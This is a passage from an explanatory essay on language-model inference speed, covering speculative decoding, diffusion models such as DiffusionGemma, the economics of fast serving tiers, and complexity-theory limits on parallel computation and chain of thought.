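Multi-token prediction is a related method in which developers train a model, or a small module attached to it, to predict several upcoming tokens, which the system then uses as drafts. Google built such drafters for Gemma 4, its family of open models. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives speeds for a mixture-of-experts version that has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them per token. On one H100 with a single request, multi-token prediction raised the speed from 204 tokens per second to 303, a gain of 49%. The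 report also gives an average of 1.4 tokens per pass, which would allow a gain of at most about 40%, so the two speeds probably come from different tests.

Mixture-of-experts models gain less because different tokens use different experts. This Gemma model uses eight of 128 experts per layer for each token, plus one that every token shares. By Erdil's formula, checking five tokens would require reading about 28% of the experts instead of 6%, more than four times as much data. The actual increase is probably smaller, because neighbouring tokens tend to use some of the same experts. For 256 tokens, the formula predicts that the model would use almost all 128, but Google DeepMind measured about 84.

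Newer drafters write a whole block of tokens in one pass, which removes most of the time spent drafting token by token. But they guess each token without knowing the others in the block, and Google DeepMind notes that later tokens are accepted less often. *Adaptive DHiSparse* (2026) describes two attempts to fix this. DSpark adds a small network that works through the block in order, while DFlash2 selects from several candidates for each position. According to Google DeepMind, the best speculative decoding methods produce three to six tokens per pass with eight-token drafts.

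Some methods relax the check. Ordinarily, the system discards the rest of the draft after one mismatch, even if the drafted wording was just as good. *Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (2026) proposes that the large model judge in one pass whether each opening portion of a drafted answer is correct. The system can then keep longer stretches of the draft, but it no longer guarantees that the large model would have written the same text with the same probability.

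### Drafting while the large model checks

In ordinary speculative decoding, the draft model can't continue until the check determines how many of its tokens the system accepts and which token follows them. Kumar and colleagues avoid most of this wait by putting the draft model on a separate chip. While the large model checks one draft, the draft model prepares continuations for the most likely outcomes. If one of these outcomes occurs, the next draft is ready immediately. Otherwise, the system drafts again in the usual way.

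The system can't prepare for every outcome, because the token after the accepted drafts could be almost any word in the vocabulary. It prepares more continuations for outcomes that are more likely. Kumar and colleagues predicted this token correctly up to 90% of the time. They also adjusted how the draft model picks tokens to make the large model's replacements easier to predict, which somewhat lowers the acceptance rate.

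The system was tested with Llama 3.1 70B on four H100s and a one-billion-parameter draft model on a fifth, generating one answer at a time. On average, it was about 30% faster than the best speculative decoding method in the comparison, and almost five times as fast as generating one token per pass. The tests covered maths, code and chat, and the system always picked the large model's most likely token.

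Overlapping the two steps saves at most the time drafting would have taken. If drafting takes 30% as long as a check, the system is at most 30% faster, unless it also uses the extra time to write better drafts. More draft chips let it prepare for more outcomes, but each doubling of the number of guesses removes only a fraction of the remaining misses.

The method also works less well for large batches, because all the answers wait if any one of them needs a new draft. If each answer had a 90% chance of a prepared draft, a batch of 16 would avoid waiting in only 19% of rounds. Kumar and colleagues therefore switch to a much faster fallback at larger batch sizes, which in their tests returned random tokens. *When Parallel Drafter Meets Parallel Speculative Decoding* (2026) tries to avoid misses altogether. Its drafter does most of the computation in advance for every point where a rejection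 could occur, and a small network finishes the draft once the next token is known.

### How diffusion models write

A diffusion language model writes a block of text by starting with noise and repeatedly correcting it. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind made by retraining the Gemma 4 model described above, works on 256 tokens at a time:

1. The system fills the block with random tokens.
2. In one forward pass, the model predicts the probabilities for all 256 positions. Each position can draw on the prompt, the finished text and every other position in the block.
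3. The system picks a token for each position and keeps those it is most certain of, until their combined uncertainty reaches a limit. It replaces the rest with new random tokens.
4. It repeats the process for up to 48 passes, and stops early once the model is confident and its predictions no longer change.

This takes about 12 passes on average, plus one more to store the finished block in the KV cache, so DiffusionGemma produces about 20 tokens per pass. It still has to produce the blocks one after another, but a 1,000-token answer takes about 50 passes instead of 1,000.

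Step 3 limits how many tokens the system keeps at once because tokens chosen at the same time can conflict. Suppose a sentence could equally well end in "New York" or "Los Angeles". If the system picks both words at once and independently, it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. A model that writes in order avoids this because it picks "York" after writing "New".

DiffusionGemma can correct such a mistake in a later pass, since it can still change any token in the current block. Each pass also receives the model's previous predictions, which helps keep the tokens consistent with one another. But once a block is finished, its errors stay in the text. Too few passes can also cause repetition, such as "the the the", though Google DeepMind reports that this is now rare.

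With more passes, the model chooses fewer tokens at once, but the gain in speed is smaller. After the first stage of training, DiffusionGemma's answers kept improving up to 192 passes per block, almost one for each token. A second stage trained it to reach good answers in fewer passes. This raised the number of tokens per pass from about 5 to nearly 20 and added 10 points to its average score on two difficult benchmarks.

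### Measured speed and quality

Each of DiffusionGemma's passes processes 256 times as many tokens as a pass of the original Gemma model but takes 3.2 times as much GPU time. Much of the extra time comes from reading more experts. Google DeepMind expects that a dense model's feedforward blocks would take less than twice as long.

The table shows Google DeepMind's own comparison, which ran one request at a time. GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. Speeds are averages over seven benchmarks.

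| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction | 1 H100 | 303 | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, one token per pass | 1 H100 | 204 | 79.8 | 71.4 |
| DiffusionGemma, using diffusion | 1 H100 | 1,479 | 73.2 | 69.1 |
| Mercury 2, high reasoning effort | public service | 600 | 75.2 | 79.4 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash 100B | 8 B200s | 375 | 68.7 | 39.4 |
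| Nemotron Diffusion 14B | 1 H100 | 49 | 47.0 | 28.6 |

The speeds aren't strictly comparable. The Gemma models used 8-bit weights, while LLaDA and Nemotron used 16-bit weights, which Google DeepMind estimates typically make a model about a third slower. Google DeepMind estimated Mercury 2's speed from responses over the internet.

DiffusionGemma writes almost five times as fast as Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction, but it scores 8 or 9 points lower on both benchmarks. The gap is wider on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, where it scores 69.1 to Gemma 4's 88.3. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the two are almost equal.

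Writing many tokens at once probably causes much of this loss. When DiffusionGemma writes one token per pass with the same weights, its AIME score rises to 84.2. But its answers are also longer in that mode, and the longer reasoning may account for some of the improvement. Google DeepMind gives several other reasons for the gap with Gemma 4, including the limited retraining and the emphasis on speed during the second stage.

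DiffusionGemma's answers are also shorter, which adds to the gain in speed. They averaged about 4,000 tokens over the seven benchmarks, compared with about 7,200 for Gemma 4. At the measured speeds, an answer of average length takes DiffusionGemma roughly 2.7 seconds and Gemma 4 roughly 24 seconds.

Diffusion models were already fast before DiffusionGemma. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes Mercury, from Inception Labs, as the first commercial one and reports that it generates over 1,000 tokens per second per user on standard GPUs, with quality similar to that of leading models built for speed. Like Mercury, Google's Gemini Diffusion (2025) was available to outside developers only through the company's own service. DiffusionGemma's weights are public, and the software company Unsloth has reported running it at up to 2,000 tokens per second on an Nvidia RTX 6000.

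These results come mostly from single chips, and a larger diffusion model would have to split its work among many. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, processing 256 tokens at once instead of one would increase each exchange between chips from 32.8 KB to 8.4 MB, close to the 10 MB at which Erdil expects network bandwidth to matter more than the fixed delay. Checking five tokens in speculative decoding would require only 164 KB per exchange.

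Diffusion also loses its advantage in total output when many people use the same chip. With more than about 32 requests at once, Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction produced more total tokens per second than DiffusionGemma, though Google DeepMind hadn't yet tuned its software for large batches.

### Text that is easy to draft

Both methods work best when the next words are predictable, as in standard code, fixed formats and copied passages. When Google DeepMind had DiffusionGemma extract information as JSON, a structured data format, or fix a bug in a Python program, the model finished in two or three passes. The corrected program was mostly a copy of the original.

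When an answer repeats earlier text, a system can draft tokens without a draft model. Leviathan and colleagues suggest searching the conversation for an earlier occurrence of the most recent words and proposing whatever followed them there. This should work well for requests such as rewriting a story with a different ending. In the survey's tests with Vicuna-33B, a method of this kind made generation almost twice as fast for one type of text, but only 6–7% faster for two others.

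Harder problems slow diffusion down somewhat. DiffusionGemma produced 23 tokens per pass on HumanEval, a set of basic programming exercises, and 15 on harder problems from the competition site Codeforces. Its speed fell from 1,838 to 951 tokens per second, partly because the Codeforces answers were about ten times as long and so took longer to read back from the cache. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about wording and format, was among the slowest cases. DiffusionGemma produced only nine tokens per pass on it with reasoning switched off.

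Drafting also helps less when the system picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. In Leviathan and colleagues' translation test, the best draft model gave a 2.6-fold speed-up under those conditions, compared with 3.4-fold when the system always chose the most likely token. Several words can be reasonable at the same point in a sentence, and the draft model may choose a different one from the large model.

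## What faster answers cost

Most providers could write each answer faster than they do. They hold back because a faster answer takes up more chip time, and the tokens written in that time have to pay for it. A system of N chips that advances b answers together writes b tokens in each pass. If a pass takes t seconds and a chip costs R dollars per second, then

cost per token = N × t × R / b.

Erdil assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. The 70-billion-parameter model with one-byte weights took 21 milliseconds per token on one H100, so a sole user would pay about $11.60 per million tokens. If about the critical batch size of 295 users shared the chip, each would get the same speed for about 4 cents per million tokens. This estimate ignores the KV caches, which slow everyone down as more users join.

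### The cheapest token and the fastest one

Adding chips also raises the cost, though only slightly at first. The table adds costs to Erdil's simple model of Llama 3 70B, with 16-bit weights and unlimited network bandwidth. The batch stays at the critical size, about 303 answers by Erdil's rounded figures.

| H100s | Tokens per second | Cents per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 89 | 8.2 |
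| 8 | 155 | 9.5 |
| 16 | 219 | 13.4 |
| 26 | 235 | 20.3 |
| 104 | 159 | 120 |

Going from one hypothetical chip to eight raises the cost per token by only 22%. Going from 16 chips to 26 raises the speed by 7% and the cost per token by 51%. Beyond 26, adding chips makes the answer slower. A provider using 104 chips would pay almost 13 times as much per token as one using eight, for nearly the same speed.

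In this model the fastest token costs only 2.6 times as much as the cheapest, and Erdil shows that the ratio approaches three for large models. Reading the weights takes the same total chip time however many chips share the job, so the extra cost comes entirely from time spent on exchanges. Adding 1% more chips shortens the reading by about 1% and lengthens the exchanges by about half a percent. Speed peaks when the exchanges take twice as long as the reading, because the two effects then cancel. At that point, each token uses three times as much chip time as the reading alone.

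### Why the real range is wider

In 2024, the fastest Nvidia-based provider of Llama 3 70B charged 90 cents, more than nine times the simple model's cost at the same speed. Some of the difference was presumably profit, and some may reflect too few users to fill the batches. The simple model also leaves out the time needed to send data between chips.

All the answers in a batch share each read of the weights, but every answer adds its own data to each exchange between chips. In Erdil's example, eight H100s exchange results for a model 10,000 numbers wide. With 100 answers per chip, sending the data adds about 16 microseconds to each exchange. Over the 320 exchanges that Llama 3 70B needs per token, that would add about 5 milliseconds, longer than the whole token takes on 26 chips in the simple model. With 10 answers per chip, the delay would fall to half a millisecond, but only a tenth as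 many users would share the cost of the chips.

Small batches give mixture-of-experts models an additional speed gain because fewer answers need fewer experts. Erdil's fuller model includes both effects and assumes speculative decoding, with Llama 3 8B as the draft model and an 80% acceptance rate. The table compares a compromise between speed and price with the highest speed possible regardless of cost. The costs in the last column are calculated with the formula above, for a system that writes a single answer.

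| Model | Compromise, tokens/s | Cost per million | Maximum, tokens/s | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 116 | $1.10 | 215 | $36 |
| Llama 3 70B, 8-bit | 107 | $0.27 | 189 | $71 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit | 61 | $1.31 | 122 | $219 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, 16-bit | 128 | $0.54 | 199 | $349 |

On 54 H100s, DeepSeek-V3 generates 247 answers at once, each at 116 tokens per second. On 14 H100s, it generates a single answer at 215 tokens per second. That answer arrives 1.85 times as fast, but each token costs about 33 times as much. Fourteen chips are enough because a single answer needs few of the model's experts.

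The dense Llama models could probably run very close to their maximum speeds for much less than these prices. Generating a second answer at the same time would add only a little data to each exchange, so two users could split the cost and hardly notice the slowdown.

The cheaper setups also depend on demand. To generate 247 DeepSeek-V3 answers at once, at 116 tokens per second each, a provider needs customers for almost 29,000 tokens every second. With less demand, it has to run smaller batches or use fewer chips.

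A provider may be using its hardware well even when utilization is low. Erdil asks whether a provider that runs 16-bit Llama 3 70B at 70 tokens per second on eight H100s, using 15% of their arithmetic capacity, could do better. One of the best setups in his fuller model, without speculative decoding, is almost identical. It generates 69 tokens per second for each of 127 simultaneous answers, at 52 cents per million tokens. Erdil estimates that each chip generation from the V100 to the H100 raised the speed available at a given cost by around 25%.

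### A small loss of speed for a large saving

Adding users slows a system's answers least when it starts with only one user. Davies and colleagues at NVIDIA Research calculate that slowing Llama 3 70B from 2,059 tokens per second to 1,913, with a context of 4,000 tokens, raises total output per watt nearly 30-fold. They describe the slowdown as about 10%, but these figures give 7%. They use output per watt to approximate output per dollar.

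The speeds match their calculation for 128 chips with current memory. A pass for one user takes about 0.49 milliseconds, and reading another user's cache adds little more than a thousandth of a millisecond. When about 30 users share the chips, the pass takes 0.04 milliseconds longer, so each user loses about 7% of their speed while total output rises 28-fold. Slowing each user to 42 tokens per second would increase the total another 14-fold, to its maximum of about 400 times the output with one user.

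Serving many users at once increases total output less when contexts are long, because the caches take up more of both the reading time and the memory. At 128,000 tokens, the maximum total output on the same chips is only about 14 times what one user gets. Davies and colleagues also find a smaller effect for Llama 3 405B.

The formula counts a fixed delay for each exchange but no time for sending data, so it probably understates the slowdown. Generating thirty answers at once would put about half a megabyte into each exchange, which takes 1.1 microseconds to send over an H100's links. With 240 exchanges per token, each user would get about 1,270 tokens per second instead of the 1,913 the formula gives. Each answer would arrive 38% more slowly than if it ran alone, but total output would be about 19 times as high.

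### What speed is worth to customers

A cost curve doesn't determine which speed a provider should offer. To choose one, Erdil supposes that the value of a token rises with some power of the speed at which it arrives, so customers look for the highest value of

(tokens per second)^α / price per million tokens.

A customer will pay up to twice as much for twice the speed if α is 1, and up to eight times as much if α is 3. Erdil writes in the text that α has to be about 3 for the model to match market data from 2024, but his caption for the table of compromise setups gives 4, which would make doubled speed worth 16 times the price. Running DeepSeek-V3 at its maximum speed wouldn't be justified at either value, because it costs 33 times as much for a speed-up of 1.85 times, which would be worth only 6.4 times the price if α is 3 and 11.8 times if α is 4.

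The exponent is chosen to make the model fit prices, not taken from a survey of what customers would pay. Using one exponent for everyone also treats all customers as valuing speed equally. Someone watching a program being written on the screen presumably cares more about speed than someone who wants 10,000 documents sorted by morning.

### Fast tiers for the same model

AI companies now let customers choose whether to pay more for faster answers. On 7 February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast at six times the usual price, though an introductory discount halved the fast-mode price until 16 February (Willison, 2026). For Opus 4.8, Anthropic cut the price of fast mode from six times the usual price to twice, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for developers lists fast mode for Opus 5.5 at $8 per million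 input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, twice the standard price. The *Fast mode* page for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lists Fable 5.2 at $16 and $80, also twice the standard price.

OpenAI had been selling a similar service called priority processing. On 30 July 2026 it renamed the service Fast mode and increased the speed for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *Fast mode* guide. Two weeks later, *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a faster tier, Ultrafast, which runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras's wafer-scale hardware at up to 750 tokens per second.

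| Model and tier | Speed | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 2.5× | 6× | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | up to 2.5× | 2× | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast preview | up to 14× | – | August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fast mode | up to 2.5× | 2× | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to 2.5× | 2× | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | – | 6× | November 2026 |
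| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast | – | 3×, then 6× from March 2027 | November 2026 |

Neither the Ultrafast announcement nor OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives both speeds and prices. The 14-fold speed-up and the sixfold price apply to different models, so they can't simply be combined. All the speeds are the companies' own claims, and most are upper limits.

If Ultrafast's 750 tokens per second is 14 times the standard speed, GPT-5.6 Sol normally generates about 54 tokens per second. A 10,000-token answer would take about three minutes on the standard tier, 75 seconds in Fast mode and 13 seconds in Ultrafast.

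These prices don't show what speed costs the companies. Anthropic cut its fast-mode price from six times the standard rate to twice the standard rate without claiming any less speed, and the reason could be better software, fuller batches or a smaller profit margin. Anthropic says only that fast mode runs the same model in a faster configuration. The reseller Vercel's page, *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, describes this as more computing power for each request, which would fit either smaller batches or more chips per answer. A price of twice the standard rate is plausible given Erdil's simple model, in which going from four chips to 26 makes Llama 3 70B run 2.6 times as fast and costs about 2.5 times as much per token.

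The tiers suggest that one exponent can't describe every customer. If every customer had an exponent of 3, an answer that arrives 2.5 times as fast would be worth nearly 16 times the price, and everyone would have bought fast mode even at six times the standard rate. At twice the rate, anyone with an exponent above about 0.76 should buy it. Yet both companies still sell standard speed, and OpenAI offers discounts to customers who can wait. On some models, background requests cost 30% less if OpenAI has two hours to complete them and 40% less if it has eight.

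Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other interactive work, and standard speed for long tasks that run unattended. Switching partway through a conversation costs extra because the two speeds use separate caches. The first time a customer turns on fast mode in a conversation, they pay the full input price for everything already in it.

### Faster writing, shorter queues and smaller models

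The wait for a complete answer is roughly

time in the queue + prefill time + tokens in the answer / serial speed.

Suppose a request waits two seconds in a queue, prefill takes half a second, and the model then writes 1,000 tokens at 50 per second. The user waits 22.5 seconds for the full answer. If the model wrote 2.5 times as fast, the wait would fall to 10.5 seconds, while skipping the queue would reduce it only to 20.5.

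Anthropic's fast mode changes the last term. Anthropic says it mainly raises output tokens per second rather than shortening the time to first token. xAI's priority tier, described in *Advanced API Usage*, changes the first term. xAI schedules priority requests ahead of standard ones when it has capacity, and charges more per token. This can help a great deal at busy times, but it doesn't make the model generate tokens faster.

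OpenAI's service gives requests priority and also sets speed targets for some models, including ones released before the service was renamed. *Fast mode for API Customers* lists minimum speeds that OpenAI aims to meet 99% of the time, such as 50 tokens per second for GPT-5 and 80 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it lists none for the GPT-6 models. If a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may process some requests at standard speed and charge the standard price for them.

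Customers can also get faster answers by choosing a smaller model. In Fast mode, GPT-5.6 Luna, the speed-focused member of the family, has a minimum speed of 100 tokens per second and costs $2.40 per million output tokens, compared with $40 for Sol. Luna is also faster than Sol, but its answers may not be as good. OpenAI wrote in its Ultrafast announcement that real-time speed had until then usually required a smaller or more specialised model.

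## Problems whose steps must be done in order

Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions, but 512 adders working at once can finish in ten rounds. A list twice as long needs only one more round, given enough adders. Other calculations seem impossible to split up this way. One example is squaring a number a million times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large fixed number. A thousand processors would finish this hardly any sooner than one.

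### A calculation designed to be slow

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, proposed using this calculation to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it before a chosen amount of time had passed, however many computers they had. The sender multiplies two large secret primes to get a number n, then publishes n, a starting number and the number of squarings. The final remainder unlocks the message.

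With n = 77 and a starting number of 2, the first four squarings give 4, 16, 25 (the remainder when 256 is divided by 77) and 9 (the remainder for 625). Each squaring needs the previous result. The sender can skip this work by using the factors of 77, 7 and 11. A million squarings raise 2 to the power 2^1,000,000. Anyone who knows the factors can replace this exponent with 16, its remainder after division by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60. The answer is then 9, the remainder when 2^16 = 65,536 is divided by 77.

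A solver could also notice that the sequence for 77 repeats every four steps. If n has hundreds of digits, the sequence takes far too long to repeat for this to help, and finding the factors takes longer than doing the squarings. Extra processors can share the arithmetic inside each squaring, which helps a little. A faster processor shortens every squaring, so the solving time depends on the speed of the best single machine and hardly at all on the budget.

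Rivest and colleagues rejected a simpler lock, a key short enough to find by trying every possibility, because N computers could split the keys among them and finish N times as fast. They had no proof that repeated squaring can't also be split up, and wrote only that they knew of no obvious way to parallelize it. In 1999 their laboratory at MIT used a repeated-squaring puzzle to lock a time capsule. After solvers completed the squarings, Rivest described the capsule's opening in a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*.

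### Which problems need few rounds

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the number of rounds grows with the input size, n. The class NC contains the problems that parallelize well. They can be solved in a number of rounds that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of n, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². Adding n numbers is in NC because it takes about log₂ n rounds, which is ten for a thousand numbers and 20 for a million.

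For problems in a smaller class, TC⁰, the number of rounds doesn't grow with the size of the input. The basic operations here are logic gates that can take any number of inputs. They include the majority gate, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. With these gates, even adding n numbers takes a fixed number of rounds.

Both classes lie inside P, the problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The problems in P that seem hardest to divide are called P-complete. Any problem in P can easily be translated into any P-complete problem, so a method that solved one P-complete problem in few rounds would do the same for all of P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a network of logic gates given its inputs. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates in order.

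| Problem | Rounds needed as the input grows | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7 | Fixed | TC⁰ |
| Combining a sequence of shuffles of five objects | Grow with the logarithm | NC, believed to be outside TC⁰ |
| Checking whether one-way roads lead from A to B | Grow with a small power of the logarithm | NC, believed to be outside TC⁰ |
| Finding a circuit's output | No method known that needs so few | P-complete |
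| Repeated squaring with secret factors | No shortcut known | Not known to be P-complete |

Finding out which junctions are connected by road only seems to require steps done in order. A driver has to take the roads one after another, but processors can list all pairs of junctions joined by one road, then join these routes end to end to find all pairs within two roads of each other, then four, then eight. With 1,000 junctions, ten such rounds cover every possible route.

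Most theorists believe that P-complete problems lie outside NC, but nobody has proved this, or even that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Most of the results below about what a model can't do without more steps depend on such conjectures.

### The limit on a single forward pass

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of attention and feedforward blocks. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that one forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. This is because the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the input, and within each layer, majority gates can add up attention's contributions from every earlier token in a fixed number of rounds.

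The proof applies only to models in which the number of bits in each number grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, extended the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, modeled real hardware more closely by rounding after every addition. If each number has a fixed number of bits, one pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is like TC⁰ without majority gates. The proof that one pass of such a model can't tell whether a sufficiently long string contains an even number of 1s doesn't rely on any conjecture. For precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length, they proved the TC⁰ limit for fixed-point numbers but left it open for floating-point numbers, which chips normally use. *On the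 Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey from August 2026, reports that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal see this limit as a consequence of parallelism. Transformers are practical to train at enormous scale because they need so few sequential steps, and any other design that scales equally well will probably have similar limits.

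These theorems concern one fixed model and inputs that keep getting longer, so they don't give a length at which an 80-layer model fails. Combining a million shuffles in pairs takes 20 rounds, so 80 layers could in principle be enough if each round took no more than four layers. This doesn't show that training would find that method.

### What a chain of thought adds

Each pass can build on the tokens written before it, and Li and colleagues use this to make a transformer imitate a circuit, writing each gate's output as one token. Suppose a circuit has inputs x and y, and its first gate computes "not x" while its second computes "y and the first gate's output". If x is 0 and y is 1, the model first looks up x and writes 1. It then looks up y and the token it has just written, and writes 1, the circuit's output.

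A chain of T tokens can therefore simulate any circuit with T gates. If the chain's length can grow polynomially with the input length, such chains can solve every problem in P. They can also solve some problems outside P, because Li and colleagues allow a different model for each input length.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses a single model for every input length and obtains exactly P. The transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, generating one token per machine step. The construction needs an idealised form of attention, in which a token can't attend to itself, and a small change to how layers rescale their inputs.

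How much a chain adds depends on its length compared with the input:

| Length of the chain for an input of n tokens | Effect on what the model can solve |
|---|---|
| Grows with log n | Little or none |
| Grows with n | Can follow any system with a fixed number of states, such as a sequence of shuffles |
| Grows with a power of n | Can solve every problem in P |

A short chain of tokens adds little because parallel hardware can test every possible chain at once. If a model writes ten tokens that can each be only "yes" or "no", there are 1,024 possible chains, and the hardware can keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. With 1,000 such tokens there are about 10^301 possible chains, which is too many to test, so the only practical method is to write the tokens in order.

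The tokens also have to carry intermediate results. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots before its answer, as many as a solution would need, and did no better than when it answered immediately.

Li and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on four tasks. Three are thought to need many steps done in order: combining shuffles of five objects, repeated squaring, and finding a circuit's output. On these, models were always more accurate when they wrote out the intermediate results (a chain of thought) than when they answered directly, and the gap was widest for models with few layers. Without a chain of thought, accuracy on the shuffles was usually about 20%, no better than chance. The fourth task, addition with remainders, can be done in parallel. Shallow models managed it without a chain of thought on moderately long inputs, though a chain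 still helped on long ones.

The researchers wrote the chains, so the experiment tested whether models could learn to follow a method, not whether they would discover one. The squaring task also had a shortcut. It used primes below 1,000, and for a prime p the exponent can be replaced with its remainder after division by p − 1. Models without a chain still had difficulty with the task, but because the shortcut existed, their failure doesn't show that the steps were unavoidable.

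### A wider model, a deeper model or a longer chain

Making a model wider adds hardly any sequential steps. Width can replace steps, but the width needed usually grows exponentially with the number of steps replaced. For example, a model could memorise the result of every possible sequence of shuffles instead of combining the shuffles. Five objects have 120 possible shuffles, so a table for sequences of ten would need about 6 × 10²⁰ entries.

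Adding layers also provides more steps, but developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, and every token has to pass through all of them. In Erdil's simple model, doubling the number of layers doubles the time per token, so a model with twice as many layers takes about as long to write 1,000 tokens as the original takes to write 2,000. With a longer chain instead, the model can vary the number of steps, writing a few tokens for an easy question and tens of thousands for a hard one.

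Opaque serial depth is roughly the longest sequence of operations a model can perform between one readable intermediate result and the next. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that, among models with public weights, it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) finds that mixture-of-experts models probably have less of it than dense ones. Recent models that do far more sequential reasoning must therefore get most of that reasoning from longer chains of thought.

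Another option is to run the same layers several times before writing a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews results showing that these looped transformers can carry out every deterministic computation a chain of thought can, given as many repetitions as the chain has tokens. If both numbers grow only with the logarithm of the input length, looped transformers can do strictly more than the chain, because each repetition updates the results for every input token rather than only one new token. The repetitions must still run one after another, because each needs the previous one's output.

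### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues presented *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They call a problem parallel if it lies in NC (which they call TC) and inherently serial if it doesn't. They argue more broadly that machine learning needs more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation, to make progress on many important problems in reasoning, decision-making and predicting how systems change. If they are right, Lone Pine's description of intelligence as embarrassingly parallel leaves out much of what people want AI to do.

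Their simplest example is Rule 110, a system in which a row of black and white cells all update together at each step. A black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can perform any computation, so a fast parallel way to predict it would also apply to other problems.

Predicting how objects collide can also require working through the steps in order. On the paper's companion page, Liu and colleagues compare one ball bouncing in a box with five. A formula gives the single ball's position at any later time, but with five balls, each collision changes which collisions happen next. Earlier researchers showed that suitably arranged billiard balls can imitate any computer, so predicting their exact positions is as hard as computation in general.

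For sequential decisions, the paper proves a new theorem about an artificial game. A player sees a complicated circuit and a simple chain of gates, commits to one of them, and selects gates from it. The reward equals the depth of the deepest gate selected, or zero if any selected gate outputs 0. To choose well, the player has to know the depth of the deepest gate in the circuit that outputs 1, and even estimating this roughly is P-complete. If NC is smaller than P, no parallel method can guarantee any fixed percentage of the best reward, however low, across all versions of the game.

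The fourth example, answering mathematical questions, rests on an analogy between the steps of a school word problem and the gates in a circuit, since both depend on one another. Liu and colleagues conclude that such questions are "likely" inherently serial. But most school problems need fewer than ten calculations in a row, which a model with dozens of layers might fit into a single pass.

They also cite experiments in which deeper networks outperformed wider ones. On Humanoid, a task in which a simulated body learns to move, a network with eight layers of width 256 did better than one with four layers of width 4,096, despite having around 1% as many weights. This fits the hypothesis, although deeper networks may do better for reasons unrelated to serial computation, such as how they learn.

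### Diffusion models

A diffusion model improves its whole output over many passes, but Liu and colleagues argue that these passes add only a fixed amount of serial computation. According to their theorem, if each pass lies in TC⁰ and the model solves a problem reliably, then the problem is also in TC⁰, even with infinitely many passes.

The proof starts from an earlier result that the error in a well-trained diffusion model's output shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of passes. A fixed number of passes is therefore enough to give the right answer more than half the time. Running a fixed number of TC⁰ passes in sequence is still a TC⁰ computation. Taking the majority answer from many copies, run in parallel with different random noise, then removes the remaining errors.

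The theorem requires the model to be good at its training task, removing noise. This is demanding because, if a question has only one right answer, a nearly perfect model would move the input towards that answer while the input was still mostly noise, so the model would have to compute the answer by then. The theorem therefore shows that a model can't solve a problem outside TC⁰ by removing noise well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network that departs from this training goal could in principle perform any computation. Their proof also assumes that acceptable answers don't become much more varied as problems grow.

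Unlike the models in the theorem, DiffusionGemma replaces random tokens instead of removing noise from continuous values. Its later blocks can also build on earlier ones, so a long answer still works as a chain of thought. But the model makes only about 12 passes per block, so a calculation that needs 100 dependent steps within one block gets far fewer passes than it would if the model wrote one token at a time. This may partly explain why DiffusionGemma did better at competition mathematics when it wrote one token per pass.

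The order in which a model commits to its choices also seems to matter. In Sudoku tests described on Liu and colleagues' companion page, ordinary diffusion models produced plausible-looking grids that broke the rules. Versions that filled in the most certain cells first, much as DiffusionGemma does with tokens, solved the puzzles reliably.

### How much the theory rules out

The companion page says that no amount of parallel computation shortens the chain of steps in the five-ball problem, which is a stronger claim than the definition supports. A problem counts as inherently serial if the number of parallel rounds it needs can't stay close to a power of the logarithm of its size. A problem could meet that definition and still be solvable in a number of rounds equal to the square root of the number of steps, which would reduce a million steps to a thousand rounds.

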